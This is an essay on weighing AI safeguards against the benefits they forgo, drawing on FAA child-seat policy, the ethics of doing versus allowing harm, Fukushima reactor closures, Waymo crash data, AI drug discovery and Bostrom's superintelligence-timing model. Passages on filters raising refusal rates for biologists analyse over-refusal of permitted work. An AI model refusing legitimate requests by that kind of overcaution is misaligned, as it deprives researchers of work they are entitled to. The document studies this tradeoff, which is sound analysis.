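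Wiener thinks institutions neglect countervailing risks because agencies have narrow remits, some interest groups are louder than others, and tracing side effects costs money. He also warns against exaggerating these risks. Workers who strip asbestos from a building face danger, but they might otherwise be working on another dangerous site, so only the difference in risk counts against the clean-up. The same correction applies to $L$, which should exclude patients whom another drug would have saved anyway.

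Esty's *What's the Risk in Risk?*, a review of the 1995 book, describes environmentalists' perception that putting risk analysis at the centre of policy inhibits regulation. *Reconstructing Risk–Risk Analysis to Support Effective Governance of High-Risk Climate Interventions* raises a similar concern about proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. It argues that advocates of the research frame the comparison in a way that leaves out other responses and encourages too much reliance on the risky one. The same warning applies to AI, because "release it or let patients die" leaves out most of the options.

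### The child-seat case

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has applied netting to the rule that lets a child under two fly on an adult's lap. The FAA agrees that an infant is safer in a properly secured child seat. But if it required one, families would have to buy another ticket, and some would drive instead, which is more dangerous.

In 1995 the FAA told Congress that a child-seat rule would cause more deaths than it prevented. Neither the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, nor the American Academy of Pediatrics accepted this, according to the health news service HealthDay. A White House commission then recommended the rule, according to the Associated Press' *FAA Decides Children Under 2 Won't Need Plane Tickets* (2005), and the FAA started drafting one. The NTSB's *Summary Board Action* records that the FAA dropped the draft in January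 2004 in favour of an education campaign.

In 2005 the FAA made final its refusal to require child safety seats on aircraft, which disappointed the NTSB. Shackelford's *FAA decides not to mandate use of child safety seats on aircraft* (2005) quotes the FAA's administrator, Marion Blakey, as saying that if extra tickets made some families drive, "we're inadvertently putting too many families at risk". The FAA also let airlines provide more kinds of child restraint, a small step towards a risk-superior option.

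The full calculation is in the FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs Related to Requiring the Use of Child Restraint Systems* (2011). For a ten-year period it goes like this:

- *Price.* The average party has 2.2 people plus an infant. Buying 3.2 tickets instead of 2.2 raises the cost of flying by about 45%.
- *Switching.* The FAA assumed that a third of these families would drive on trips under 500 miles. The share falls to 22% for trips of 500 to 749 miles, 15% up to 999 miles and 5% up to 1,499 miles. That moves 11.3 million family trips onto the roads, about 14% of the total.
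- *Distance.* Those trips add 6.4 billion vehicle miles.
- *Road risk.* Interstate highways have 11.4 deaths per billion miles for family vehicles. The FAA doubled this because the families would have twice as many people in the car as usual. It then cut the figure because passengers are safer than drivers, and because parents with children on board drink less and drive more slowly. After a small addition for pedestrians and cyclists, the rate was 11.3.

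Multiplying the distance by the rate gives 72 extra deaths. Child seats would have saved three infants in the previous 32 years, none of them in the last 17, so the FAA assumed they would save one infant in the next ten to fifteen years. In the notation above, $R$ is 1 and $L$ is 72.

The switching rates are uncertain. The FAA concedes that research has not established how readily families move between planes and cars. It based its rates on the share of travellers who already drive each distance, which is weak evidence of what people who now fly would do. But the conclusion would hold even if the rates were much too high. If road deaths rise in proportion to the number of trips that switch, the rule would cause as many deaths as it prevents when only about one family in 500 drives instead. Even if the FAA had overstated the road deaths fivefold, there would still be 14 for each infant saved.

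Other researchers reached a less lopsided answer. The University of Washington's *Proposal to require child restraint seats in airlines could cause more deaths* (2003) describes a study that put the break-even point at 5 to 10% of families switching to driving. It counted only deaths among young children, whereas the FAA counted everyone who might die in the diverted trips. It also cites an earlier FAA estimate that the rule would prevent five deaths in ten years, rather than one. On those figures, the rule might prevent more deaths than it causes if tickets for young children were cheap enough.

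With a factor of 10, netting and the sacrifice rule both reject 72 deaths for one infant saved. They would give different results if the seats saved five infants and led to 14 road deaths, leaving ticket money aside. The sacrifice rule would require the seats because 14 is less than 50, which is 10 times the number of infants saved, but netting would still reject them because 14 is more than five.

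The FAA counted the road deaths even though each one depended on a family's own decision to drive. By that standard, an AI developer would still count the patients' deaths despite its limited control over treatments. But the FAA's job was easier in two ways. Much the same people faced both risks, so it wasn't protecting one group at the expense of another. It also had decades of road statistics, while there is no comparable data for the treatments a model might discover.

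### Whether the reasons for the factor still apply

Netting multiplies the net benefit by $D$ before comparing it with money. The sacrifice rule multiplies $R$ by $D$ before comparing it with other people's lives, which is much harder to justify. In *ALARP—What does it really mean?*, Jones-Lee and Aven (2011) set out to resolve the apparent conflict between ALARP and ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which uses a factor of 1. A higher factor needs a reason that suits what is being given up, whether money or lives.

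**Uncertainty** is the most respectable one. Say an analyst's best guess for $R$ is 100, but 10 and 1,000 are equally likely. The average of the three is 370, so multiplying the best guess by 3.7 merely corrects it. Unfortunately for the safeguard, the same goes for $L$. A best guess of 300, with 30 and 3,000 equally likely, averages 1,110, and the safeguard still loses three lives for each one it saves. Uncertainty favours safety only if $R$ is the more uncertain of the two. If $L$ could be half or double its best guess but no further off, it averages 350, and the safeguard comes out slightly ahead. (If $R$ is already a true average, as in the formulas above, it needs no correction, and a factor for uncertainty counts the same thing twice.)

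**Aversion to disasters** is a stronger justification for gross disproportion here. HSE gives extra weight to accidents such as a major explosion in a built-up area, and may consider how many children and elderly people are nearby. Patients who miss a treatment die one at a time in different hospitals, while a catastrophe kills people together and destroys their families and institutions too. Still, the extra weight governments give to this has sometimes been modest. Kletz reports official values of £1.2m for preventing a death on the roads and £2.8m on the railways, a ratio of about 2.3. He thought a factor of ten might be defensible because some forms of death are more unpleasant than others, but he was arguing for spending more money, not for letting ten patients die to prevent one death in an explosion. Extinction may be worse than its death toll implies, but the reason is the loss of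 the future, which a dislike of large accidents doesn't capture.

HSE's higher factor for members of the public fits the idea that people shouldn't bear a risk they never agreed to. The neighbours of a chemical plant didn't agree to the explosion, but the patients didn't agree to the delay either. The philosopher Jessica Flanigan, writing in Cato Unbound, argues that people can consent to take dangerous drugs but can't consent to policies that make them suffer or die while they wait. Her argument supports a patient's right to accept danger for himself, but releasing a dangerous AI model would also expose everybody else, including people who would gladly have waited. Since neither group consented, the lack of consent can't justify a factor unless exposing someone to danger is worse than failing to rescue them.

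That leaves **the firm's self-interest**. HSE accepts a firm's costs only if they are realistic, because a firm that wants to avoid a precaution has a reason to inflate them. An AI developer that earns money from a release has the same reason to inflate $L$, which is harder to check than a contractor's quote. Suspicion is still justified, perhaps more so, but it is a reason to doubt the developer's estimate, not to give the patients' lives less weight. A regulator that distrusts a claim of 300 deaths should cut the claim to what the evidence supports. If an independent body had produced the same figure, the regulator would have no reason to divide it by ten.

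### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

A more direct defence of the factor is that killing people is worse than letting them die. This argument has four premises when applied to the developer.

1. If the developer releases the model and a catastrophe follows, the developer has done harm to the victims.
2. If the developer withholds the model and patients die, it has only allowed them to die.
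3. Doing harm is harder to justify than allowing the same amount of harm.
4. What is true of certain harms is also true of risks, in proportion to their size.

If so, an expected death from release should count for more than one from waiting, as the sacrifice rule assumes.

Most people accept premise 3 when they consider a case like Driver, which *Doing, Allowing, and the State* uses. Five people are drowning, and you can reach them in time only by running over someone who has fallen on the road with a broken leg. It seems wrong to drive on. If so, killing one person is worse than failing to save five, and the implied factor is above 5.

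The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the dispute over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. James Rachels imagined one man who drowns his young cousin in the bath, and another who means to do it, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. The second man seems just as bad. Warren Quinn replied that two unjustified acts can be equally wicked even though one kind takes much more to justify. In his view, if others could injure you whenever they stood to gain more than you lost, your body wouldn't really belong to you. Jonathan Bennett was unpersuaded because he thought the difference between doing and allowing harm came down to how many of the things you could have done would have led to the death, which hardly seems morally important.

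Premise 4 is shakier, at least as a source of numbers. In Driver, the death is certain and the victim is in plain view. It is much less clear that an ambulance service must save more than five patients for every pedestrian its vehicles kill. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise a more general problem. Almost anything we do may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so under a strict ban on doing harm, it seems we should do as little as possible. One solution is to give the extra weight only to harms that someone can foresee, which would include an AI catastrophe that the safety team has already described in a report.

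Premise 1 depends on how the catastrophe happens. If the system itself causes it, the developer started the harmful process. If a user engineers a virus with the model's help, the user's decision comes between the developer's work and the harm, so the developer's part is less direct. Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on norms that nobody has yet established.

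The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen rejects premise 2. In his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023, he argues that any slowing of AI "will cost lives", and that deaths the missing AI would have prevented are "a form of murder", as Fortune (2023) reported. He assumes that AI can save lives "if we let it", as quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023). Horowitz and Andreessen (2023) discussed the essay in a podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*.

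A critic writing in Fortune (2023) the next day asked whether anybody seriously wanted to slow AI in medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI could end. The second question is more damaging, because his claim counts $L$ but leaves out $R$, which is the reverse of the ignoring rule's mistake. "Murder" is also the wrong word, because it implies an intention to kill, and a developer that delays a model for safety doesn't want patients to die. But people can kill without intending to, so part of his claim remains unrefuted.

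### A firm's own drug and a regulator's ban

Suppose a company invents a heart drug but keeps it in the laboratory for a year because of doubts about its safety, and people die whom the drug would have saved. Under Jeff McMahan's test for withdrawing help, a person merely allows the harm if they provided the help themselves and it either still needs their support or hasn't started working yet. The company made the drug and no patient has received it, so on this test the company allows the deaths. Frances Kamm reaches much the same conclusion for a different reason, which is that the patients lose only what they would have had through the company's help. The company may still be to blame, just as parents who let their child starve are to blame. But it hasn't killed anyone, and by the same reasoning Andreessen's charge fails against a developer that holds back its own model.

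Now suppose the company is ready to sell the drug, but a regulator forbids the sale for a year. Because the regulator doesn't own the drug, its position looks more like that of a man who pulls away a firefighter's net while somebody is falling. McMahan would class that as doing harm. Flanigan similarly argues that officials who enforce the US Food and Drug Administration's bans actively kill patients, according to Anomaly's review of her 2017 book *Pharmaceutical Freedom*.

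Anomaly answers that building codes and traffic laws would then kill people too, since under any set of rules some people die who would have lived under another. Perhaps an agency can do no better than choose rules that everyone has reason to accept in advance. Somebody who didn't know whether they would be the patient or the victim would presumably want the rule with fewer deaths, which is the rule an agency picks by netting. The dispute over drugs continues. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complains that drug approval is based on the whole population and not on the dying patient in front of the doctor. The Antonin Scalia Law School describes a choice between earlier access and less uncertainty, which the law gives to the regulator even when a patient would choose differently.

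The case for calling a ban "killing" is much weaker when the product endangers people other than its user. Flanigan herself accepts controls on antibiotics, because careless use breeds resistant bacteria that threaten everyone. A heart drug mainly endangers the person who takes it, but an AI model that might cause a catastrophe endangers people who never use it. Suppose that in Driver a police officer stops the car before it reaches the man in the road, and the five drown. It would be strange to say that the officer killed them, because the driver had no right to reach them by running over the man.

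Timothy Hall's account explains why the officer is innocent. He thinks the morality of denying people a resource depends largely on who has a right to it. But this makes the argument circular for a regulator. Blocking a release wrongs the patients only if the developer was entitled to release the model, and the gross disproportion test is supposed to settle whether it was.

Some lawyers would drop the distinction for governments. Sunstein and Vermeule (2005), in *Is Capital Punishment Morally Required?*, argue that a government is always choosing between sets of policies, so it can't excuse the deaths under one set by calling them omissions. They cite a study suggesting that each execution deters about eighteen murders. If that is right, they say, a state without the death penalty faces a "life-life tradeoff" and may be obliged to execute. Steiker (2005), in *No, Capital Punishment is Not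 Morally Required*, calls the deterrence studies highly suspect. She adds that a government's special duties don't make the murders it fails to deter morally equal to executions. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* similarly replies that a government has extra reason both to protect its citizens and to avoid harming them, so the balance between the two doesn't change.

If Sunstein and Vermeule are right, a regulator should count $R$ and $L$ equally. Even if their critics are right, the distinction between doing and allowing harm may not favour the safeguard. *Doing, Allowing, and the State* argues that a government doesn't authorise an act merely by failing to prohibit it. A regulator that permits a release therefore allows any harm the developer causes, whereas a ban is the regulator's own act. So although the distinction gives a developer a reason to wait, it doesn't give a regulator a matching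 reason to require the delay.

This matters in the case where $R$ is 100 and $L$ is 300. A developer who believes that causing a death is at least four times as bad as failing to prevent one should hold the model back. The 100 deaths then count as at least 400, which exceeds 300 by more than enough to cover the £100m counted at a tenth of its value. A regulator with the same figures would need some other reason to order the delay.

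## How much benefit an AI safeguard forgoes

In that example 300 patients die because the developer waits, but the 300 was an assumption. A developer with a real model would have to estimate the number.

$L$ is the number of lives people would save without a particular safeguard, minus the number they save with it. Critics of a safeguard often describe what AI as a whole could do for medicine, but hardly any safeguard forgoes all of that. A cancer researcher can still use a model to look for drug targets even if it refuses questions about making viruses more contagious. If a company holds back its newest model for a year, hospitals still have last year's model or a rival's.

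So $L$ depends on what everyone else is doing. If two companies have equally good models, either could delay alone without forgoing any benefit, while a general pause that stopped both would forgo a full year's benefit.

### Benefits that come late, or never

Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. If a safeguard delays it by a year, 1,000 people die who would have lived. The loss stops growing once the treatment arrives.

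Denying the treatment to a few people can do more harm than delaying it for everybody, because the denial goes on. If a restriction keeps the treatment from a tenth of patients for 20 years, 2,000 people die. Use restrictions and limited access tend to work this way. A company might vet large hospitals quickly, for instance, while small clinics never get through the paperwork. (The company can also end this kind of loss whenever it likes, by admitting more users.)

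Other benefits are lost until someone rediscovers them. If a one-year delay bankrupts the only team working on the treatment, and nobody else finds it for 15 years, the toll is 15,000. The benefit of a vaccine is similarly lost if it arrives after the epidemic has passed. A short delay can do permanent damage, but anyone who claims this should be able to identify the team or the epidemic, because in most fields several groups are pursuing the same discovery.

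### From a death toll to lives forgone

For a medical research model, an estimate of $L$ multiplies four numbers:

$$L = N \times a \times t \times b$$

- $N$ is the number of people who die, during the affected period, of diseases the model might help with.
- $a$ is the share of those deaths that treatments found with AI could prevent.
- $t$ is the share of those preventable deaths that the treatments would reach in time, after trials, approval, manufacture and payment.
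- $b$ is the share of that benefit that this particular safeguard blocks.

The loss from a safeguard usually comes later than the safeguard itself. If the developer holds its model back during 2027, and a drug takes eight years to get from an idea to a pharmacy, the people affected are those who would have taken the drug in 2035 and have to wait until 2036. A model that helps doctors catch missed diagnoses works at once, so holding it back for that use affects patients in 2027.

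Here is the calculation for a one-year delay, with a low and a high value at each step. All the figures are illustrative.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| $N$: deaths in the affected year | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| $a$: share that AI could prevent | 2% | 30% |
| $t$: share of those that treatment would reach | 1% | 20% |
| $b$: share of that benefit the delay blocks | 5% | 80% |
| $L$: lives forgone | 5 | 48,000 |

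None of these values is unreasonable. The low value for $b$ fits a developer whose rivals have similar models, and the high one fits a developer far ahead of its rivals. But the high answer is 9,600 times the low one. If the delay saves 100 lives on average, as in the earlier example, the low answer implies 20 lives saved for each one lost, and the high answer implies 480 lost for each one saved.

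It is unlikely that all four guesses are too high or too low together. Suppose each range has a 90% chance of containing the truth, the errors are independent, and each is as likely to be a doubling as a halving. The combined 90% range then runs from about 40 lives to about 5,800, with an average near 1,500. That is still 141 times from bottom to top. (The errors probably aren't independent. A model good enough to raise $a$ might also speed up trials and raise $t$, which widens the range again.)

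Knowing $N$ exactly would only shrink the range from a factor of 141 to a factor of 134. The number of people who die each year, worldwide or of one disease, contributes the least uncertainty of the four numbers, even though arguments about delay quote it most. Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the other three.

### Deaths after Japan closed its reactors

Economists have tried to measure the lives lost because Japan shut down its nuclear reactors as a precaution. Nuclear power supplied about 30% of the country's electricity before March 2011, when a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The government then shut down the other reactors in stages, and by May 2012 none was running. Power companies burned more fossil fuel and raised their prices.

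*Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) argues that higher electricity prices led households to use less energy, which increased deaths in very cold weather. It estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths from 2011 to 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28% of the population. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total is about 4,600, or a little over 1,100 a year. Neither figure includes deaths from the extra air pollution.

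The paper compares these deaths with the accident's own toll of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation. But the closures should be compared with the disasters they might have prevented, not the one that had already happened, as a reader pointed out in a comment on a blog post about the paper. In the notation used above, the study estimates $L$ but not $R$. If a second meltdown would have killed 10,000 people, the closures would have had to cut the probability of one by 46 percentage points over the four years to break even on cold-weather deaths alone. That is a lot to expect of them, but calling the closures a mistake requires doing this calculation first.

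Other researchers dispute the size of $L$, and even its sign in summer. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, estimated about 7,710 premature deaths a year, nearly seven times the scaled-up figure above. They studied the government's energy-saving campaigns as a whole instead of prices alone. The government set each region's savings target based largely on how much the region had relied on nuclear power. Tokyo's region had to save 15% in 2011, while Okinawa, which had no nuclear power, had no target. He and Tanaka compared how sharply deaths rose with extreme temperatures under higher and lower targets. The worst effects came on very hot days, because people used less air conditioning, as the government had asked. In the Tokyo and Tohoku areas, the average air-conditioner setting rose from 24.1°C to 26.4°C in the first summer.

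But Kim, Gasparrini and colleagues (2017), in *Heat-Related Mortality in Japan after the 2011 Fukushima Disaster*, had already looked for these heat deaths and found a decrease. They used records of 2.2 million deaths in the warm months of 2008 to 2012. In the 15 prefectures that cut electricity use most, a hot day (hotter than 95% of days in the season) raised the risk of death by 8% before the earthquake and 2% after it, compared with a day of middling temperature. In Tokyo, Kim and colleagues found no significant link between electricity savings and heat deaths. Perhaps the campaigns also led families to watch elderly relatives more closely in hot weather, though that is a guess. The study leaves out winter, so it doesn't contradict the finding about cold.

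Ko (2026), in *Extreme Temperatures and Health Impacts*, found that home solar panels, which shield a household from electricity prices, reduced temperature-related deaths in Japan between 2009 and 2014. This is consistent with the idea that people die when they can't afford to heat or cool their homes. But Ko's figures also make 7,710 look high as a count of heat deaths. Each day averaging over 30°C raised that month's deaths by 0.43%, and the average prefecture had little more than one such day a year. With roughly 100,000 deaths a month in Japan, that comes to about 500 heat deaths a year from all causes, including those unrelated to saving electricity. The 7,710 figure is about fifteen times as high, though the two studies don't match exactly, since He and Tanaka count delayed deaths and the big cities are hotter than the average prefecture.

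Japan had complete death records and a sudden policy that affected some regions more than others, so researchers had nearly the best data they could hope for. Their estimates still range from fewer summer deaths to nearly 8,000 extra deaths a year. A developer's predictions about the effect of treatments that nobody has discovered will probably be less accurate.

How the government managed the shortage also mattered. Higher prices explain only 10 to 30% of the fall in electricity use, according to He and Tanaka, who credit most of the rest to appeals and social pressure. If they are right about heat, the government could have prevented many of the deaths by telling old people to leave the air conditioning on. Those deaths were due more to the energy-saving campaign than to the closures, so a fair estimate of $L$ for the closures would leave out whatever a sensible government could have avoided.

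### Driverless cars

The benefits lost by delaying an AI system are easiest to measure for driverless cars. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It compares its crashes with those average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
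|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Crashes with any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Waymo publishes the percentages and the number of crashes avoided, and the counts here are calculated from those. Because three serious crashes is a small number, luck could explain some of the gap. The top of the usual 95% range for a count of three is about nine. If the cars' true rate were near nine crashes over that distance, the reduction would still be 85%.

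These are Waymo's own figures. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, separately compared about 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human ones. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes, almost exactly what Waymo found. For crashes of every severity, the reduction was 68%. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the data covered few miles.

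Several objections remain. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data for driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data for human drivers. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars keep to cities Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison also leaves out freeways, as well as crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because police records omit untouched vehicles too. Excluding those crashes is fair, but it can miss harm. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 crashes, describes an SUV that tried to get round a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. From that description, the comparison would exclude the crash both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo.

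The benefit also depends on which drivers robotaxis replace. Waymo's benchmark is all drivers, including drunk drivers, but robotaxis mostly take work from professional drivers. Impact NYC claims that Waymo has more serious crashes than New York's existing for-hire fleet. Miller (2026) says this claim is wrong. Waymo says no public crash and mileage records for taxi fleets are good enough to make the comparison, so the question remains open.

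None of this seems likely to reverse the result, so taking the cars off the road for a year would probably lead to more injury crashes. When the fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. At the rates in the table, the same mileage would also avoid about 645 crashes with any injury a year. Waymo hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths separately. At 11.4 deaths per billion miles, the figure the FAA used for families on interstate highways, human drivers would cause two or three deaths over a year of that driving, so a fleet of this size is probably saving only a few lives a year.

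A delay may forgo far more than that if it also holds back growth. Suppose driverless cars will spread until they save 2,000 lives a year, and a one-year ban now pushes every later stage back by a year. The total shortfall over the years of growth is then 2,000 lives, one full year at the final rate. If the company catches up quickly after the ban, the loss stays at two or three. An estimate that is wrong about whether the company catches up can therefore be off by a factor of about a thousand. The same question arises for AI models, and a developer that claims the larger number has to argue that the lost time would not be made up.

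Safety precautions can also protect the benefit. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a woman after another car had knocked her into its path. Public confidence fell and both driverless programmes closed. If more testing had prevented those crashes, it might have brought driverless cars sooner.

The record also shows how badly the sacrifice rule can go wrong. If we treat a ban on Waymo's cars as a safeguard and count injury crashes instead of lives, the ban would have prevented the 183 crashes that the cars had, so $R$ is 183. Human drivers would have had 1,024 crashes in their place, so the forgone benefit $L$ is 1,024. With a disproportion factor of 10, $D \times R$ is 1,830, which is more than $L$, so the sacrifice rule requires the ban. The ban fails under netting because it would have led to 841 more injury crashes.

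### Medicine and science

No AI system that discovers drugs has a record like Waymo's. Most claims about how much delay harms patients rest on forecasts. The best known is in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), where Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He defined powerful AI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and running as millions of copies, and he thought it might arrive as early as 2026.

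If he is right, researchers would make ten years of ordinary progress in each year of the fast period. Starting that period a year late would leave medicine nine years of ordinary progress behind where it would otherwise have been, because researchers working unaided would make only one year of progress during the delay.

Two years later, the forecast's claims about discovery look more plausible than they did. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859 (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes general-purpose models designing new proteins, which usually requires specialised software. Lab tests showed signs of binding to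 all five targets. About 11% of the individual designs worked, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026).

These results differ greatly in how long they take to check. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. Lean's community certified it the next day, after several independent checks. A protein that binds to its target still has to work in cells, then in animals, then in people, and testing in people takes years however good the design is.

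Rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that Insilico Medicine found with AI, shows how many years clinical testing can take. The company dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes last before approval, on 9 September 2026. *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026) calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well. A better AI model released tomorrow would not make the patients' lungs respond any sooner.

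Slow trials limit what faster discovery can achieve. Say a drug takes four years to discover and eight to test, and AI makes discovery four times as fast. Discovery then takes one year, but the total falls only from twelve years to nine.

If a safeguard withholds the AI for the first year, the researchers do a quarter of the discovery work without it. The AI then finishes the remaining three-quarters in nine months. The drug reaches patients after nine years and nine months, so withholding the AI for a year delays the drug by nine months. If the AI had only doubled the speed of discovery, the drug would have been six months late.

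The delay could forgo even less benefit if trials already have a queue. If a laboratory has three years of ideas waiting to be tested, a fourth year's ideas would have to wait behind them. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. The results are self-reported, and two of the study's three sponsors sell or build AI, though a sponsor trying to promote its product probably wouldn't have chosen the finding about backlogs.

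Amodei reasonably replies that AI should produce better candidates as well as more of them. Most drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI raised the success rate from one in ten to two in ten, the same number of trials would yield twice as many drugs, and the queue would matter much less. He also expects better drugs to speed up trials, which are slow partly because so many drugs barely work. This is statistically sound, since a trial of a drug with twice the effect needs only about a quarter as many patients to detect it. The main uncertainty is whether AI can choose drugs that well, and rentosertib's trial will provide only one data point.

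The 2026 results are a good reason to raise $a$, the share of deaths that AI could eventually prevent, but there is much less reason to raise $t$, the share that treatments would reach in time.

This year's discoveries also bear on $b$, the share that a safeguard blocks, because some came from models that the public couldn't use. An internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, according to Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026). A startup using a non-public Anthropic model proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum computers, as The Quantum Insider reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). Withholding a model from the public therefore doesn't stop all the science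 it could do. But it leaves the company to decide which problems get attention, and the company may choose mathematics over diseases such as sleeping sickness.

### What present safeguards block

Developers already restrict models in ways that deprive some people of benefits. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its new model Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because it was much better at hacking than earlier models. Those organisations were to use it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing. On 9 June the company launched a model of the same class for general use, according to its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Most people therefore waited about two months for that level of ability.

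What did the wait cost defenders outside the programme? Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. And finding them may not have been what held defenders back. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by the security firm VulnCheck of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger. Maintainers had fixed 217, and another 4,866 were waiting. More people with the model could have found more flaws, but the repairs were already far behind. (Unless, of course, the maintainers had used the model to write the repairs.)

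Claude Fable 5 came with a milder kind of use restriction, which sends some requests to a weaker model. A biologist whose question triggers the filter still gets an answer, so the only loss is the difference in quality between the two models' answers. That difference could be zero for a routine question about a lab protocol. It would be largest on hard problems near the limit of the better model's ability, where legitimate questions are also hardest to distinguish from dangerous ones.

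Outright refusals are easier to count. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested filters that Anthropic designed to block help with chemical and biological weapons, among other things. The filters raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. For most users this is a small burden, but the average doesn't show how the extra refusals were distributed. If biologists accounted for 1% of the traffic and all the extra refusals fell on them, the filters would have blocked 38% of their requests. The average would be the same if the refusals were spread evenly across all users, though biologists would then hardly have noticed them.

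If AI saves each researcher seven hours a week, as the survey of scientists suggests, a filter that blocked every use would take roughly 70 hours a week from a ten-person laboratory, the equivalent of nearly two full-time posts. A filter on dangerous biology would block only some of those uses, so the laboratory would lose less time. But the seven-hour figure may understate the loss if the model can solve problems the researchers couldn't solve however long they worked.

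There is no published estimate of the health losses from these refusals and delays, such as how many patients will die because a filter refused a virologist or because a hospital's security team waited until June for a better model. Estimating deaths from a refusal rate would require finding out who the refused users were, whether they got the answer elsewhere, and what happened to the research when they didn't.

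## Delay, AI risk and the lifespans of people now alive

Nobody has counted the patients who died because of a particular filter, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) has modelled what people would lose by waiting for a much bigger benefit, AI that could stop them from ageing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people now alive should want superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He uses a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose, but his calculations cover only people alive today.

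Bostrom compares building superintelligence to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. Without the operation, the patient might live for some months, with a small risk of dying each day. The operation could kill them immediately, but if it succeeds they gain many years in better health. They could also wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day without superintelligence.

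### Launching now or never

In Bostrom's simplest model, the only choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. He assumes that without superintelligence, people would live another 40 years on average. (Global life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30.) He assumes that with superintelligence, medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

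Let $x$ be the chance that the launch kills everybody. Launching raises life expectancy if

$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any $x$ below 97.1%.

The general version uses the fact that someone with a constant yearly chance of death $m$ lives another $1/m$ years on average. Call that chance $m_0$ before superintelligence and $m_1$ after a successful launch, and let $q_0$ and $q_1$ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Then launching is better if

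$$(1-x)\frac{q_1}{m_1} > \frac{q_0}{m_0} \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad x < 1 - \frac{q_0 m_1}{q_1 m_0}$$

If superintelligence added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the threshold would fall to 33.3%. If those years were also twice as good, it would rise to 66.7%. The 97% figure therefore depends on AI ending ageing, and better treatments for particular diseases would justify only a much lower threshold.

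Bostrom notes that $x$ could also stand for the share of humanity that the launch is expected to kill. One commenter objected with a case in which a launch would certainly kill 97% of people and give the other 3% another 1,400 years. In the model, this is equivalent to a 97% chance of extinction, and almost everyone would find it monstrous. Anyone who cares at all about humanity continuing should think the extinction gamble is even worse, since the surviving 3% could have descendants. Bostrom replied that the model was meant only to show when life expectancy goes up, not that such a risk is acceptable. He added that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting technology proceed, even if the numbers are the same.

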